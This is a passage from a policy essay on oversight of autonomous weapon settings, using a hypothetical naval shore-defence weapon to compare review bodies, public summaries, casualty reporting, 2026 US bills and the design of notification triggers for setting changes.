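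It would also be better to draw a separate sample after each important change to the settings. If the commander lowered the score at the start of November, only about 50 of 300 cases spread evenly over the year would come from after the change.

Finally, the reviewers should report in writing to somebody who can act. They should record the configuration's fingerprint and date, how they chose their cases, the error rates and their uncertainty, and anything they asked for but did not get. The reply should include sworn evidence of testing, like the evidence the surveillance court demanded in 2009. If the navy promises to restore the score of 0.95, the reviewers should keep the finding open until they have checked the new fingerprint and rerun the test cases.

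### Committee staff or a special court

Committee staff are independent of the president, and the members they work for can cut a weapon's funding. They can also be thorough. Senate Intelligence Committee staff read more than six million pages for a study of the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects. The study took over five years, during which the CIA searched computers the staff were using, as the committee's chair complained to the Senate (Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*). Reviewers of a weapon should therefore work on computers they control.

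Reviewers can gradually adopt the agency's view, a problem known as capture. A source told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that staff need high-level clearances and know that crossing people inside the system may end their careers. Staff from other fields are less exposed to this pressure but often know less about the subject. Two of the aides involved in overseeing drone strikes had spent most of their careers on the Senate's agriculture committee.

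Split jurisdictions also weaken oversight. The armed services committees would oversee the shore-defence weapon, but the intelligence committees might have to oversee a similar one used by the CIA. Hathaway and colleagues propose having more members sit on several committees, briefing committees jointly, letting members share secrets with colleagues in defined circumstances, and setting up a national security council within Congress to coordinate. They oppose a single super committee. They also object to a proposed cybersecurity committee because it would unite cyber oversight but separate it from related work elsewhere. Deeks's joint committee on AI could have the same fault, since its staff might understand the software but know little about the base's mission. Joint briefings would be the easiest of these reforms to try first.

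A special court would be the most independent reviewer in the United States, because federal judges have life tenure, and it could order changes. But the surveillance court was a poor examiner until somebody told it what to look for. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside advisers, including technical ones, which should help. Deeks thinks its judges will press the government about the AI tools behind surveillance requests. Patel doubts that they would ask for training data and error rates unless Congress required the government to supply them. American judges are also reluctant to second-guess military decisions, which would make a weapons court's job harder. Such a court would probably be more useful for enforcing a technical reviewer's findings than for producing them.

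### A standing panel or a commissioner

A standing expert panel could keep engineers, lawyers and former officers working together for years. Deeks and Patel both use the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. The board reviews counterterrorism programs from inside the executive branch. By law it has five members, drawn from both parties and confirmed by the Senate, who serve staggered six-year terms, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, which left one Republican and too few members for the board to take formal decisions.

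Two of those members sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had also written the surveillance court's March 2009 order, ruled that the dismissals were illegal. He warned that the firings would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The case was still before an appeals court in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to protect the board.

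By then the Supreme Court had made such protection harder to defend. On 29 June 2026 it ruled by six to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding rules or suing in the government's name. Congress might still be able to protect the members of an executive-branch panel that only examines settings and reports on them, but almost certainly not if the panel could order the navy to restore 0.95.

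In Britain, a senior judge called the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees surveillance with a staff of inspectors and other judges. Starmer (2025) told Parliament that they oversee more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. For the most intrusive powers, a minister's warrant takes effect only once one of the judges approves it. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect first, and a judge reviews it within three working days. If the same deadline applied to the shore-defence weapon, a setting of 0.85 would wrongly make only about two civilian boats eligible for attack before a judge decided.

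The commissioner also has a Technology Advisory Panel of outside specialists, so the judges don't have to rely on the agencies to explain how a system works. The office examines systems as well as paperwork. Its staff carried out 380 inspections in 2022 (IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* (2024)), and its findings for 2024 included continued concerns about outdated computer systems for managing intercepted material (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*). The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years but normally can't remove them without a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

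It is hard to tell whether the office is captured. Public authorities received just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, and judges refused few of the applications that came to them, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Officials may prepare careful applications because they expect a judge to read them, or the judges may have become too trusting. Having a different team re-examine a random sample of cases would help to settle which. The office deals with surveillance, not weapons, so Parliament would need to extend its remit and the office would need staff who understand targeting.

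Britain's model is probably the best of the four where the constitution allows it, because it combines legal authority, technical advice and quick decisions. In the United States, a technical unit that works for Congress looks more promising than another board in the executive branch. GAO could host the unit, since the president cannot dismiss the head of GAO. The unit could report to every committee that oversees the weapon, which would reduce the problem of split jurisdictions. It could not order the navy to change a setting, so the committees would have to do that through legislation or funding, but unlike Rockefeller they would have engineers to explain what the setting did.

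## Writing a public summary that says something

Cleared reviewers report to officials and legislators, so voters and civilians at risk, such as fishing crews, learn nothing from a review unless somebody publishes part of it. A public summary is an unclassified account of secret rules, often with a classified annex. It should let people without a clearance judge roughly how dangerous a weapon is to civilians, notice when the danger changes, and complain to someone who can act.

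### A test from the criminal courts

US federal criminal courts, like courts-martial, can accept an unclassified summary in place of secret evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge must accept the prosecutors' summary if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

For encoded ROE, the test would be whether a summary leaves voters and legislators about as able to judge the weapon, and to object to a change, as they would be with the settings and test results in front of them. In practice, readers of an adequate summary should be able to answer four questions:

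- What may the weapon attack, and can it fire without a person's decision?
- Roughly how many civilians does it put at risk?
- Has that number risen or fallen, and why?
- Who allowed the change, and how much further may they go?

A public summary differs from one used at trial in several ways. At trial, a judge can compare the summary with the original, defence lawyers can argue that something is missing, and prosecutors who offer nothing adequate can lose the case. A ministry that publishes a poor summary faces none of these checks. The judge also knows the charge, and so what the evidence is for, whereas voters may have different concerns, such as the fishing crews or the sailors on the pier. An enemy can also read anything the public can. Voters will therefore often have to accept less detail than a defendant would get, but legislators can read the rest in the annex.

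The navy should not decide alone what a summary of its weapon covers. Committee staff could set the questions, following a practice from the courts that is still worth copying. Zacarias Moussaoui, charged in the United States over the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted evidence from captured al-Qaeda members whom the government would not produce. In 2004 an appeals court rejected the government's proposed substitutes and gave defence lawyers a part in choosing which passages of the interrogation summaries the jury would hear.

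### Three sets of drone-strike rules

Since 2013, US presidents have had written rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside conventional war zones. Three presidents kept the full text secret. The government released each text, with parts blacked out, only after lawsuits by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and The New York Times.

| Rules | What the public had at first | Redacted text released | What the text added | What stayed hidden |
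| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama, 2013 | A short fact sheet | August 2016 | Approval steps, exceptions, a report within 48 hours of each strike | One condition for every strike, the contents of target profiles |
| Trump, 2017 | Nothing official | April 2021 | A broad power to vary the standards | The rules for each country |
| Biden, 2022 | A short notice | Mid-2023 | Exceptions that the president could approve in advance | The plans for each country, some targeting criteria |

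Obama's fact sheet was a fairly good summary. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that much of the full text repeated what officials had already said in public. According to the ACLU, the government released that text after Judge Colleen McMahon doubted that it could withhold the whole document and ordered officials to show it to her. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt, but it let officials propose strikes outside the policy in "extraordinary cases". The ACLU complained in *Details Abound in Drone ‘Playbook’* that even the full text did not show what the standards meant in practice.

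Trump's officials at first refused to acknowledge that they had written new rules, and a federal court ordered them to end that secrecy in 2020 (ACLU 2020). When the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) came out, it showed that Trump had kept "near certainty" for non-combatants but allowed "variations" where necessary. Officials reviewing the policy for President Biden found that Trump's government had used these variations in separate rules for certain countries, which often required near certainty only for women and children and accepted "reasonable certainty" for civilian men, according to Gulf News' *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes Outside War Zones Disclosed*.

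This is probably the closest real parallel to the drop from 0.95 to 0.85. The main standard kept its wording while a weaker one applied to roughly half the adults. Officials had put the weaker standard in the country rules, so even someone who read the complete main text could not have found it. Thomas Bossert, who helped oversee the drafting of the 2017 policy, defended it and said nobody should replace it without examining its results. That is a fair demand, but the public could not examine the results without knowing which standard applied where.

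Outsiders can compare Biden's policy directly with its official summary. The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) describes "rigorous standards and procedures", respect for the law of armed conflict and a careful review process. It does not mention near certainty or exceptions, or whether the new rules were stricter than the old ones. Every sentence in it could be true of a much looser policy. The policy itself, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, allowed the president to approve departures from the targeting criteria in advance, as part of a country plan. A legislator who had only the notice would not have known to ask about those departures.

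It is unclear whether any of these releases helped an enemy. Matt Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, argued in a statement from Human Rights First, a group that campaigns for openness, that transparency about such standards contributes to national security. His opinion deserves some weight because he had seen the secret intelligence. But officials blacked out many of the details before each release, and they might well classify any evidence of harm. The three releases are therefore a reasonable precedent for publishing standards and exceptions, but a poor guide to what would happen if a navy published a protected distance of 500 metres.

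### What the law makes presidents publish

A US statute also requires summaries of this kind. Under section 1549 of Title 50 of the US Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the president must notify certain committees within 30 days of a change to the legal and policy frameworks for using force, and must justify the change. Reports and notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. A 2019 amendment, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the president to list each change and its justification in the unclassified part of the annual report, and to publish that part when it goes to Congress. The amendment does not mention the 30-day notices, so a president could arguably send one without publishing it. Biden's White House did publish some, including the *Notification on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2021), which disclosed that he had set interim guidance on his first day in office.

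The latest annual report, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), shows how little a government can disclose and still satisfy such a law. It states that on 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's policy and restored his own 2017 rules, but it does not explain how the two differ or why he preferred the older one. Outsiders can compare them only because the lawsuits had already forced the release of both texts, and the comparison leaves out the country rules, which contained the important exceptions last time.

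Several entries in the report contain only the words "No change", including the one on the criteria for deciding who is lawfully targetable. Yet officials Allam interviewed said the administration had broadened its target categories. Both could be true, because the entry covers only groups that the United States fights under a 2001 law, and the president relied on his own constitutional powers for the strikes in Yemen and on boats. The Somalia entry, under a heading about legal principles, is also "No change", although the policy for strikes on terrorism suspects had changed that January.

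### Counting the dead in public

Annual reports on civilian casualties let the public check the effects of secret rules without seeing the rules. Section 1057 of the defence act for fiscal 2018 requires the Pentagon to produce one. Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018) objected that the first report gave only overall totals, and that the Pentagon had not yet assessed 450 reports of casualties from 2017.

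The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) has more detail. It attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three strikes in Yemen, with a date, place and toll for each. This detail lets a reader catch a mistake that totals alone would not reveal. The table lists 68 civilians killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two figures. The totals match the table.

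The investigators relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses in Yemen, because the area was contested. Outside groups count more deaths. The Yemen Data Project counts at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and the Costs of War Project at Brown University counts 208 during Trump's second term (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The gap may narrow, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents.

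Publishing casualty figures also helps outsiders correct them. The Pentagon had previously admitted two civilian deaths in the Somalia strike at issue in Turse's lawsuit. After civil society organisations sent new information, analysts re-examined the footage with new methods and did more interviews. The 2026 report adds a third civilian death, that of a teenage boy. A count of past deaths is of little use to an enemy planning an attack, though it can serve as propaganda.

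But the correction took more than seven years, and even the annual reports come late. Under the law as the Department of Defense printed it in its report for 2020, the department should normally publish each report when it sends it to Congress. The Intercept's sources said the Pentagon delivered the 2025 report on 11 August 2026, and it became public later that month, according to Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed's office complained that the Pentagon had delayed the report for months and had still not accounted separately for the Minab school strike. Casualty reports also cover only harm that has already happened, so a weapon that had not yet fired would not appear in one, whatever its score.

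### Three summaries of the shore-defence weapon

Suppose the commander lowers the minimum score from 0.95 to 0.85 at the start of November and the navy has to publish a summary. A cautious press office might write this:

> The base's defences comply fully with the law of armed conflict. Commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The system meets rigorous standards, and the guard force takes care to spare civilian vessels.

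The first sentence gives a legal conclusion without evidence. The second uses an undefined phrase from the Pentagon directive, which obscures the fact that the weapon can fire without a person's decision. "Rigorous" has no measurable meaning, and "takes care" repeats the written rule. The navy could have published the same three sentences in October, so readers can't tell from them that the danger has grown tenfold.

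An engineer who wanted to be open might write this instead:

> The weapon attacks open boats under 12 metres that approach the pier at more than 25 knots and score at least 0.85. It holds fire if a ferry is within 500 metres of the target. The operator has 10 seconds to cancel.

An attacker could exploit nearly every number in this version. It also fails the adequacy test, because it doesn't tell a voter how many civilian boats are at risk or that the score used to be higher.

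A better summary describes what the settings do:

| Summary | Reason for the wording |
| --- | --- |
| "The weapon may attack small, fast boats near the base. It can fire without a person's decision unless an operator cancels." | Voters need both facts, and a competent attacker would assume them. The length, speed and veto time stay secret. |
| "It holds fire if a ferry or fishing pier is close to the target, or if it loses contact with its operator." | These are limits without numbers. If officials insist on hiding the rule for a lost link, they should state that they have left out a rule. |
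| "In November the commander changed a setting so that the weapon would miss fewer attackers. This puts more civilian boats at risk." | Readers get the direction of the change and the reason for it. Adding "in fog" would suggest to an enemy when to attack. |
| "At current settings, the navy expects the weapon to treat 101 to 500 civilian boats a year wrongly as targets, up from 10 to 50. Operators and other safeguards may stop some of these attacks." | The bands contain the true figures of 240 and 24. The last sentence explains that an eligible boat is not necessarily a sunk one. |
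| "The commander may not exceed 500 a year without approval from the Secretary of the Navy." | This expresses the approved range as a danger to civilians, which a voter can judge, instead of as a score. |
| "An independent reviewer with access to the settings and tests checked this summary on 20 November." | Readers know that someone compared the summary with the secret file, and when. |

Publishing figures as bands has a precedent. In July 2016 the US intelligence chief, James Clapper, reported that 473 counterterrorism strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians (DW, *US drone policy disclosed*, 2016). Someone other than the navy should fix the bands in advance, for example at 10, 50, 100 and 500, because officials could otherwise publish a band as wide as "10 to 500" and never have to change it.

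The expected number must also be an annual rate at the current settings. Ten months at 2 boats a month and two months at 20 make a total of 60 for the calendar year, but the current rate is 240 a year. Publishing the total would put the weapon in the band from 51 to 100 and understate the current danger by a factor of four. The summary also needs the line on the direction of change, because the expected number could climb from 110 to 490 without leaving its band. That line should describe the effect on civilians rather than the score, because the score's meaning depends on the software version.

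The summary leaves out how many attackers the weapon would miss. Voters need that figure to decide whether the change was worth it, but an enemy could use it to work out its chances of getting through. The figure therefore belongs in the classified annex, and its absence from the summary is probably the public's biggest loss from secrecy in this example.

### How an accurate summary can still mislead

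Officials can choose which true facts to release. The public knew about the "near certainty" standard from 2013, but the government did not clarify until July 2016 that Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan were "areas of active hostilities", where the standard did not apply (ASIL). After the Niger ambush, the Pentagon produced a classified report of 6,000 pages and a public summary of eight (Hathaway and colleagues). Eight pages can be enough, but readers could not tell whether the summary left out anything important. The navy could similarly publish an accurate error rate from tests in calm daylight and leave out the evenings when fishing boats race home ahead of a storm.

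Some wording in even the better summary could stay true after a setting changes. "Close to the target" could mean a protected distance of 500 metres or 100 metres. The navy would therefore need to disclose the direction of any change that raises the danger to civilians, including changes to settings that the summary describes only in words.

Definitions can also make a summary misleading. The Pentagon's report for 2025 lists no civilian casualties from the boat strikes, although The Intercept counts more than 120 people killed in them that year. The Pentagon excludes people it believes lost their protection by taking part in hostilities, and the report does not explain how it classified the people on the boats. If the navy decided that any boat above 25 knots was hostile, its published number of civilian boats could fall to almost zero without any change in the weapon. The summary should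 count every boat that was not in fact attacking, and someone outside the navy should identify those boats.

The numbers in a public summary are sometimes unreliable. After the cuts to the Pentagon's database and staff for civilian protection, the Department of War Inspector General (2026) warned in May that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which requires it to document and archive assessments of such harm. Officials who rely on poor records can publish a false summary in good faith, however carefully they word it.

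### Asking a cleared reviewer to certify the summary

A cleared reviewer could take over part of the judge's role by reading the secret file alongside the public summary. The reviewer should certify that the figures match the file and the tests, that the navy has left out nothing that would change a reasonable reader's opinion, and that it has updated the text since the last significant change. The reviewer should not certify whether the weapon is acceptable, because that is for voters and legislators to decide.

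Certification works well against selective release and outdated wording, because a reviewer can see the fog tests and the old protected distance. It would also have caught the reversed figures for Saada. It works less well when the file itself is wrong. The surveillance court accepted the NSA's false description of its alert list for more than two years, and a reviewer who reads only what the navy supplies could likewise certify a falsehood in good faith. The certificate should therefore state what the reviewer tested personally and what the navy refused to provide.

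The public also has to trust a reviewer whose work it cannot check. It would help if someone other than the navy appointed the reviewer, and if a second reviewer occasionally repeated the work. In Britain, the prime minister may remove secret passages from the surveillance commissioner's annual report before publication, but must tell Parliament whether anything has been removed. A weapon's reviewer should have at least that protection, along with the right to publish a one-line refusal to certify. The refusal would give legislators a reason to open the annex without revealing any setting.

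Certification would take time and money, and a navy at war might resent the wait, but it could publish the summary at once, marked as unchecked, and add the certificate later. On balance, certification seems well worth having, provided it lapses whenever a change puts more civilians at risk. Otherwise a certificate from October would still be attached to the summary in November, when the score was 0.85.

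## Designing a duty to notify changes

For a reviewer's certificate to lapse when a setting changes, somebody must tell the reviewer about the change. A notification duty is a legal duty to tell an overseer, within a set time, that a defined event has happened or is planned. The event or size of change that activates the duty is its trigger. With a well-designed duty, Congress would learn about the drop from 0.95 to 0.85 within days, rather than having to guess that there was something to ask about.

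The trigger, which defines the changes that must be reported, is the hardest part of the duty to write. Overseers receive thousands of notices and read none of them properly if it is too broad, and they are not told about changes that matter if it is too narrow.

### What US law already requires

Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of many things. The six requirements below come closest to covering encoded ROE. The report on nuclear strategy goes to Congress as a whole, and the other five notifications go to the four defence committees.

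| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | What Congress receives | Would it catch the change to 0.85? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | A lethal or capture operation, or one in self-defence, outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict | 48 hours after | Written notice of the operation | No, though it might reveal a later attack |
| Sensitive cyber operations (395) | Certain risky cyber operations, such as those with a medium or high estimate of collateral effects | 48 hours after | Written notice of the operation | No |
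| Cyber weapons (396) | Legal reviews, and each use of an approved cyber weapon | Quarterly for reviews, 48 hours after a use | Combined results of the reviews, and notice of the use | No |
| Nuclear employment strategy (491) | A new strategy that differs from the one in force | 60 days before | The changes and an assessment of their effects | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (fiscal 2024 defence act, section 251) | Any modification of the directive | 30 days after | The change and the reasons for it | No |
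| Approvals and waivers (fiscal 2025 defence act, section 1066) | None, because the report is periodic | Yearly until the end of 2029 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved or given a waiver | No, unless the change needed a new approval |

None of these duties would catch the changed setting. The two 48-hour duties for operations start only when forces act, so the committees might hear that the weapon had sunk a boat but not that someone had lowered its score a month earlier. The duty on Directive 3000.09 covers the policy for all autonomous weapons, so it would apply to the rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered in June 2026 but not to a change in one weapon's settings.

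The nuclear duty is the best model, even though it doesn't cover patrol boats. It applies to a change in the rules before anyone acts on them, and it calls for an assessment of the change's effects. Section 395 is also useful because part of its trigger is an estimate of the harm an operation might cause. The Pentagon therefore already sorts some of its secret operations by expected effect when deciding which ones to report to Congress.

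### What the 2026 bills would add

Of the several bills on autonomous weapons introduced in Congress in 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the most detailed notification duty. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the Secretary of Defense could personally waive the ban for a system for up to a year at a time. The Secretary would have to tell Congress within five days of waiving it for development or fielding. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within five days of any modification that made the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the uses already waived.

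Five days is quick, since only about three civilian boats would wrongly become eligible for attack in that time at a score of 0.85. But the duty applies only to weapons with a waiver. If the Pentagon decided that the shore-defence system already involved appropriate human judgment, the system would need no waiver and Congress would get no notices. The list of modifications also closely follows the one in Directive 3000.09, which does not mention score thresholds.

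The bill's test for a waiver is better than its trigger for a notice. For a waiver, the Secretary must certify that the weapon is no more likely to do something its commander did not intend than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Suppose human guards at the base would wrongly pick out 1 civilian boat in 2,000. The weapon passes at a setting of 0.95, where it wrongly picks out 1 in 10,000, but fails at 0.85, where it wrongly picks out 1 in 1,000. The commander could therefore make the certificate untrue by lowering the setting, without clearly triggering a notice. A better trigger would be any change that might make the certificate untrue.

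Slotkin's bill also calls for notices to include test results, the area of use and the measures taken to limit unintended attacks, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. However, these requirements refer to notices "under paragraph (1)", while the five-day duty is in paragraph (2). This looks like a drafting slip, but a Pentagon lawyer could use it to justify sending a much shorter notice about a modification.

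The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would go further and let Congress object. A weapon that no human operator continuously monitors could be exempt from the bill's main requirements only if the Secretary finds the weapon safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous supervision, notifies the defence committees of its intended use, and receives no objection from any of them for 30 days.

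This clause would not normally apply to the shore-defence weapon, which has an operator watching. It might apply if an engineer changed the lost-link setting from "hold fire" to "continue", because the weapon could then fire with nobody monitoring it. It would not apply to the change to 0.85.

The first of the objection period's two weaknesses is constitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a statute cannot let one house of Congress veto executive action, because Congress must pass a law to overturn it. A single committee's veto has the same defect. A president would probably treat the clause as a duty to notify and ignore any objection. A plain waiting period, like the 30 days before a new special access program starts, is legally safer because it only gives Congress time to pass a law or withhold money.

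The second weakness is that the committees get one notice and, it seems, nothing about later changes. Once exempt, a weapon would no longer need a fresh verification every three years. It would also be exempt from the Coons–Reed bill's general policy, and so from the bill's testing rules, which apply only to systems that policy covers. The bill would therefore require fewer checks on weapons that no person supervises than on supervised ones.

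The bill might not cover the shore-defence system. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel" targets to stop sudden or massed attacks, and it drops the directive's condition that such a weapon must defend a place or platform with people on it. There would again be a dispute over whether a crewed boat counts as materiel.

Under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, as summarised in her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), certain contractors that supply frontier AI would have to report security breaches to the Pentagon within 72 hours and "concerning model behavior" within seven days. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to tell Congress. These reports might reveal a fault in a weapon's software, but they wouldn't cover a commander's decision to lower a score, because that isn't model behaviour.

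### Records instead of notices

Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), relies on records and includes no duty to notify anyone when a setting changes. Weapons would have to record target selection, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterwards. The Pentagon would also run a central repository of incidents, modelled where practicable on aviation safety reporting.

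Units would have to report, among other events, any case in which an autonomous weapon selects a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". They would therefore have to report attacks on fishing boats that an operator cancelled, though somebody would first have to establish that the boats were civilian. The defence committees would learn of any pattern only in a classified briefing every six months.

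Representative Don Beyer introduced a House bill with a Republican and another Democrat on 17 July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. For the first five years, the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would require commanders or operators to check each target against a source that does not come exclusively from AI. It has no duty to notify changes, but the Pentagon would send one report after a year, including how far the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force.

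The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. Liang reports that the autonomy provisions largely follow the Coons–Reed bill, take substantial portions from Kelly's, and went into the base text with the Republican majority's agreement. The provisions include the target-selection records and the incident repository, which would both help an inspector or a court after something had gone wrong. But no one would learn from either that the score had changed unless someone went and looked.

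Another provision in the Senate draft, as published on Bill Sponsor, would require quick notice of a much smaller matter. The Pentagon would have 30 days to report any addition or removal of an AI model on its roadmap for GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform its staff use. Section 1048, on oversight of rules of engagement, and section 1071, on notices of sensitive military operations, could each add to the duties in the table.

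The last action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is dated 27 July 2026, when the Senate was still deciding whether to take up its defence bill. An attempt to do so on 14 July had failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Parts of the draft could still pass in the year-end package.

### How many notices anyone can read

The simplest rule would require a notice for any change to any setting. Suppose the navy has 40 units with autonomous weapons, and each changes its settings three times a week. That makes 40 × 3 × 52 = 6,240 notices a year, or 120 a week. Most would be harmless, such as a zone moved for a visiting ship. If each notice took three hours to check, checking them all would take more than ten full-time reviewers, and the notice about 0.85 would probably look like all the others.

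| Trigger | Share of changes | Notices a year | Reviewer time at three hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any change | 100% | 6,240 | About ten people, full time |
| The change loosens a limit on lethal force | 5% | 312 | About half of one person's year |
| The change leaves the approved range | 0.5% | 31 | Under three weeks |

The percentages show that the choice of trigger matters much more than the number of staff, although they are invented and a real navy would have to count its own changes.

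The narrowest trigger would produce 31 notices a year, or about one every 12 days, so a reviewer could spend several days on each. But it would miss the change to 0.85, which is within the approved range. Officials who disliked sending notices could also avoid most of them by approving a range from 0.50 to 0.99, which they would then hardly ever leave. Any widening of the range should therefore also trigger a notice.

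The 312 notices include the change to 0.85 and come to six a week, which is manageable. It is harder to decide what counts as loosening. A lower score, a shorter veto time or a smaller protected distance clearly does. If the commander moves the zone half a mile without enlarging it, the rules don't look looser, but the new zone might cover the route that fishing boats take home.

It is better to base the duty to notify on the effect of the whole configuration, for example the number of civilian boats the weapon would wrongly treat as targets in a year. This also captures the combined effect of changing several settings. If a commander loosened three settings and each change raised the danger by 20%, the total danger would rise by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. The navy would need good test data and the estimate would be rough, so some changes should trigger a notice without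 any calculation, such as adding a target class or switching the weapon to "continue" when the link fails.

The remaining changes should still go into a log that cleared reviewers can open at any time. The Senate draft already grades one kind of notice by the size of the investment. Under the text on Bill Sponsor, a Pentagon office that has briefed the committees on an equity investment would have to wait 15 business days before completing it if it is under $50 million, and 30 if it is larger. A law on weapons could similarly grade its notices by danger to civilians.

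### Ten small steps

Suppose the law requires a notice whenever a change raises the number of civilian boats at risk by 50% or more. A commander who lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85 in one step raises the number from 24 boats a year to 240, and must send a notice.

Now suppose the commander lowers the score by 0.01 at a time. If each step raises the danger by the same percentage, that percentage is about 26%, since ten increases of 26% multiply the danger by about 10. If the law compares each setting only with the one just before it, the commander can reach 0.85 in ten steps without ever owing a notice.

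Even if the commander is hiding nothing, ten officers could each make one sensible adjustment over two years without any of them seeing the total change.

The solution is to compare each new setting with the configuration in the most recent notice, even if the settings have changed since then.

| Minimum score | Civilian boats a year | Increase over the previous setting | Increase over the last notified baseline | Notice due? |
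| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 24 | – | – | Baseline |
| 0.94 | 30 | 26% | 26% | No |
| 0.93 | 38 | 26% | 58% | Yes, and 0.93 becomes the baseline |
| 0.92 | 48 | 26% | 26% | No |
| 0.91 | 60 | 26% | 58% | Yes, and 0.91 becomes the baseline |

The pattern continues, so Congress would receive five notices by the time the score reached 0.85, the first at 38 boats a year. A trigger based on the score itself, such as "any change of 0.05 or more", has the same weakness and remedy. It is a worse trigger, though, because a drop of 0.01 can mean very different things in different software.

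To make the duty harder to evade, the baseline should not reset automatically each January. Otherwise, a commander could make a small increase every year without giving notice. The law should also cover the fleet as a whole. If 40 units each put 24 civilian boats at risk a year and each raised that number by 40%, none would owe a notice, yet 384 more boats would be at risk every year. A quarterly total for all units would reveal the increase.

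### Notice before or after the change

Prior notice gives overseers a chance to stop a bad change, but the base has to wait. In the shore-defence example, one hostile boat comes each month. If fog settles in and attackers start to score 0.90, keeping the threshold at 0.95 for a 30-day notice period means the weapon will probably miss one. Notice within 48 hours after the change would not delay the base, and with the threshold at 0.85, only one or two civilian boats would become wrongly eligible as targets before Congress was told.

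For most changes, notice afterwards is better. Prior notice makes sense when a change is large and hard to defend as urgent.

| Change | Example | When to notify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widens the approved range, or lets the weapon fire when nobody can cancel | "Continue" when the link fails | 30 days before |
| Leaves the approved range, or raises the danger 50% above the last notified baseline | 0.95 to 0.85 | Within 48 hours after |
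| Anything else | The zone moves for a visiting ship, with little effect on the danger | Logged, with totals every quarter |

Even the first row needs an exception for emergencies. If the enemy starts to jam every link, a commander may have good reason to switch to "continue" that night. The commander should be able to do so and notify within 48 hours, but the change should expire after a fixed time, perhaps seven days, unless a more senior officer renews it and gives a reason. Otherwise an emergency setting could be forgotten and stay in place for years. A base could also keep the looser setting permanently by declaring a new emergency every week, so the law should count the days spent under emergency settings and treat more than, say, 30 in a year as an ordinary change.

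The notice can be short. It should give the old and new settings or their fingerprints, the software version, who made the change and why, and when the change expires. Most importantly, it should estimate how many civilian boats would be at risk and how many attackers the weapon would miss, both before and after the change. A committee that received only "0.95 to 0.85" would be no more able to evaluate the change than Senator Rockefeller was to evaluate what he heard in his briefing, so the notice should also go to reviewers who have security clearances and engineers on their staff.

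Missing a deadline should have a consequence, but most existing duties don't set one. The law could make a change to an autonomous weapon's settings lapse if nobody reports it within a week. The base would need a warning first, because a weapon that suddenly returned to its old settings during an attack would be dangerous.

### When the software changes and the settings do not

Engineers will retrain the software that scores the boats, perhaps several times a year. The minimum score can stay at 0.95 while retraining changes which boats reach it. Suppose a new version is better at recognising attackers in fog but confuses more fishing boats with them, so that 1 civilian boat in 2,000 now scores above 0.95. The number of civilian boats wrongly eligible each month rises from 2 to 10, but a reviewer who compared only the settings would see no difference.

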